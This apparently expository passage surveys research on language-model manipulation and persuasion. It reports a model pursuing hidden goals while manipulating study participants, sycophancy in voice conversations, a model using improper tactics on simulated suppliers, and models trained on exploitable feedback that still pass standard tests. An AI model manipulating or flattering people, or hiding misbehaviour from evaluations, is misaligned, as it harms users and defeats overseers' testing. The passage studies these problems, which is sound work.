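Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model discussed public policy, finance or health with them while pursuing a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. They found that it could manipulate when prompted to, and that it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

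How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Developers therefore can't judge a model's influence just by counting forbidden tactics, since a model might use few and still be very persuasive, or use many that people see through. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass people's reasoning. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans such techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

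Models don't follow these rules reliably. The GPT-4o update reached users before OpenAI withdrew it, and *The AI's Poker Face* still found sycophancy in nearly all of its voice conversations. Wei and colleagues also cite a simulated business in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used improper tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. These examples show that violations happen, but not how common they are in everyday use.

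Violations are also difficult to test for. After Williams and colleagues trained their models on exploitable feedback, the models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety training could improve the test scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A model that misbehaves with only 2% of users is especially hard to catch with tests that average over all users.

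Building the rules into training seems to help. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and good conduct by giving models guidance on acceptable strategies and using a reward that penalised misconduct. Teaching models to detect fabricated evidence did not reliably help on its own.

Even a model that followed such rules could become better at avoiding reactance. The rules target deception, manipulation and excessive agreement, and call for politeness even when a model disagrees with its user. A model that learned to make accurate, courteous and well-timed arguments would not obviously break any of them. Whether its users benefited would depend on what it asked them to do.
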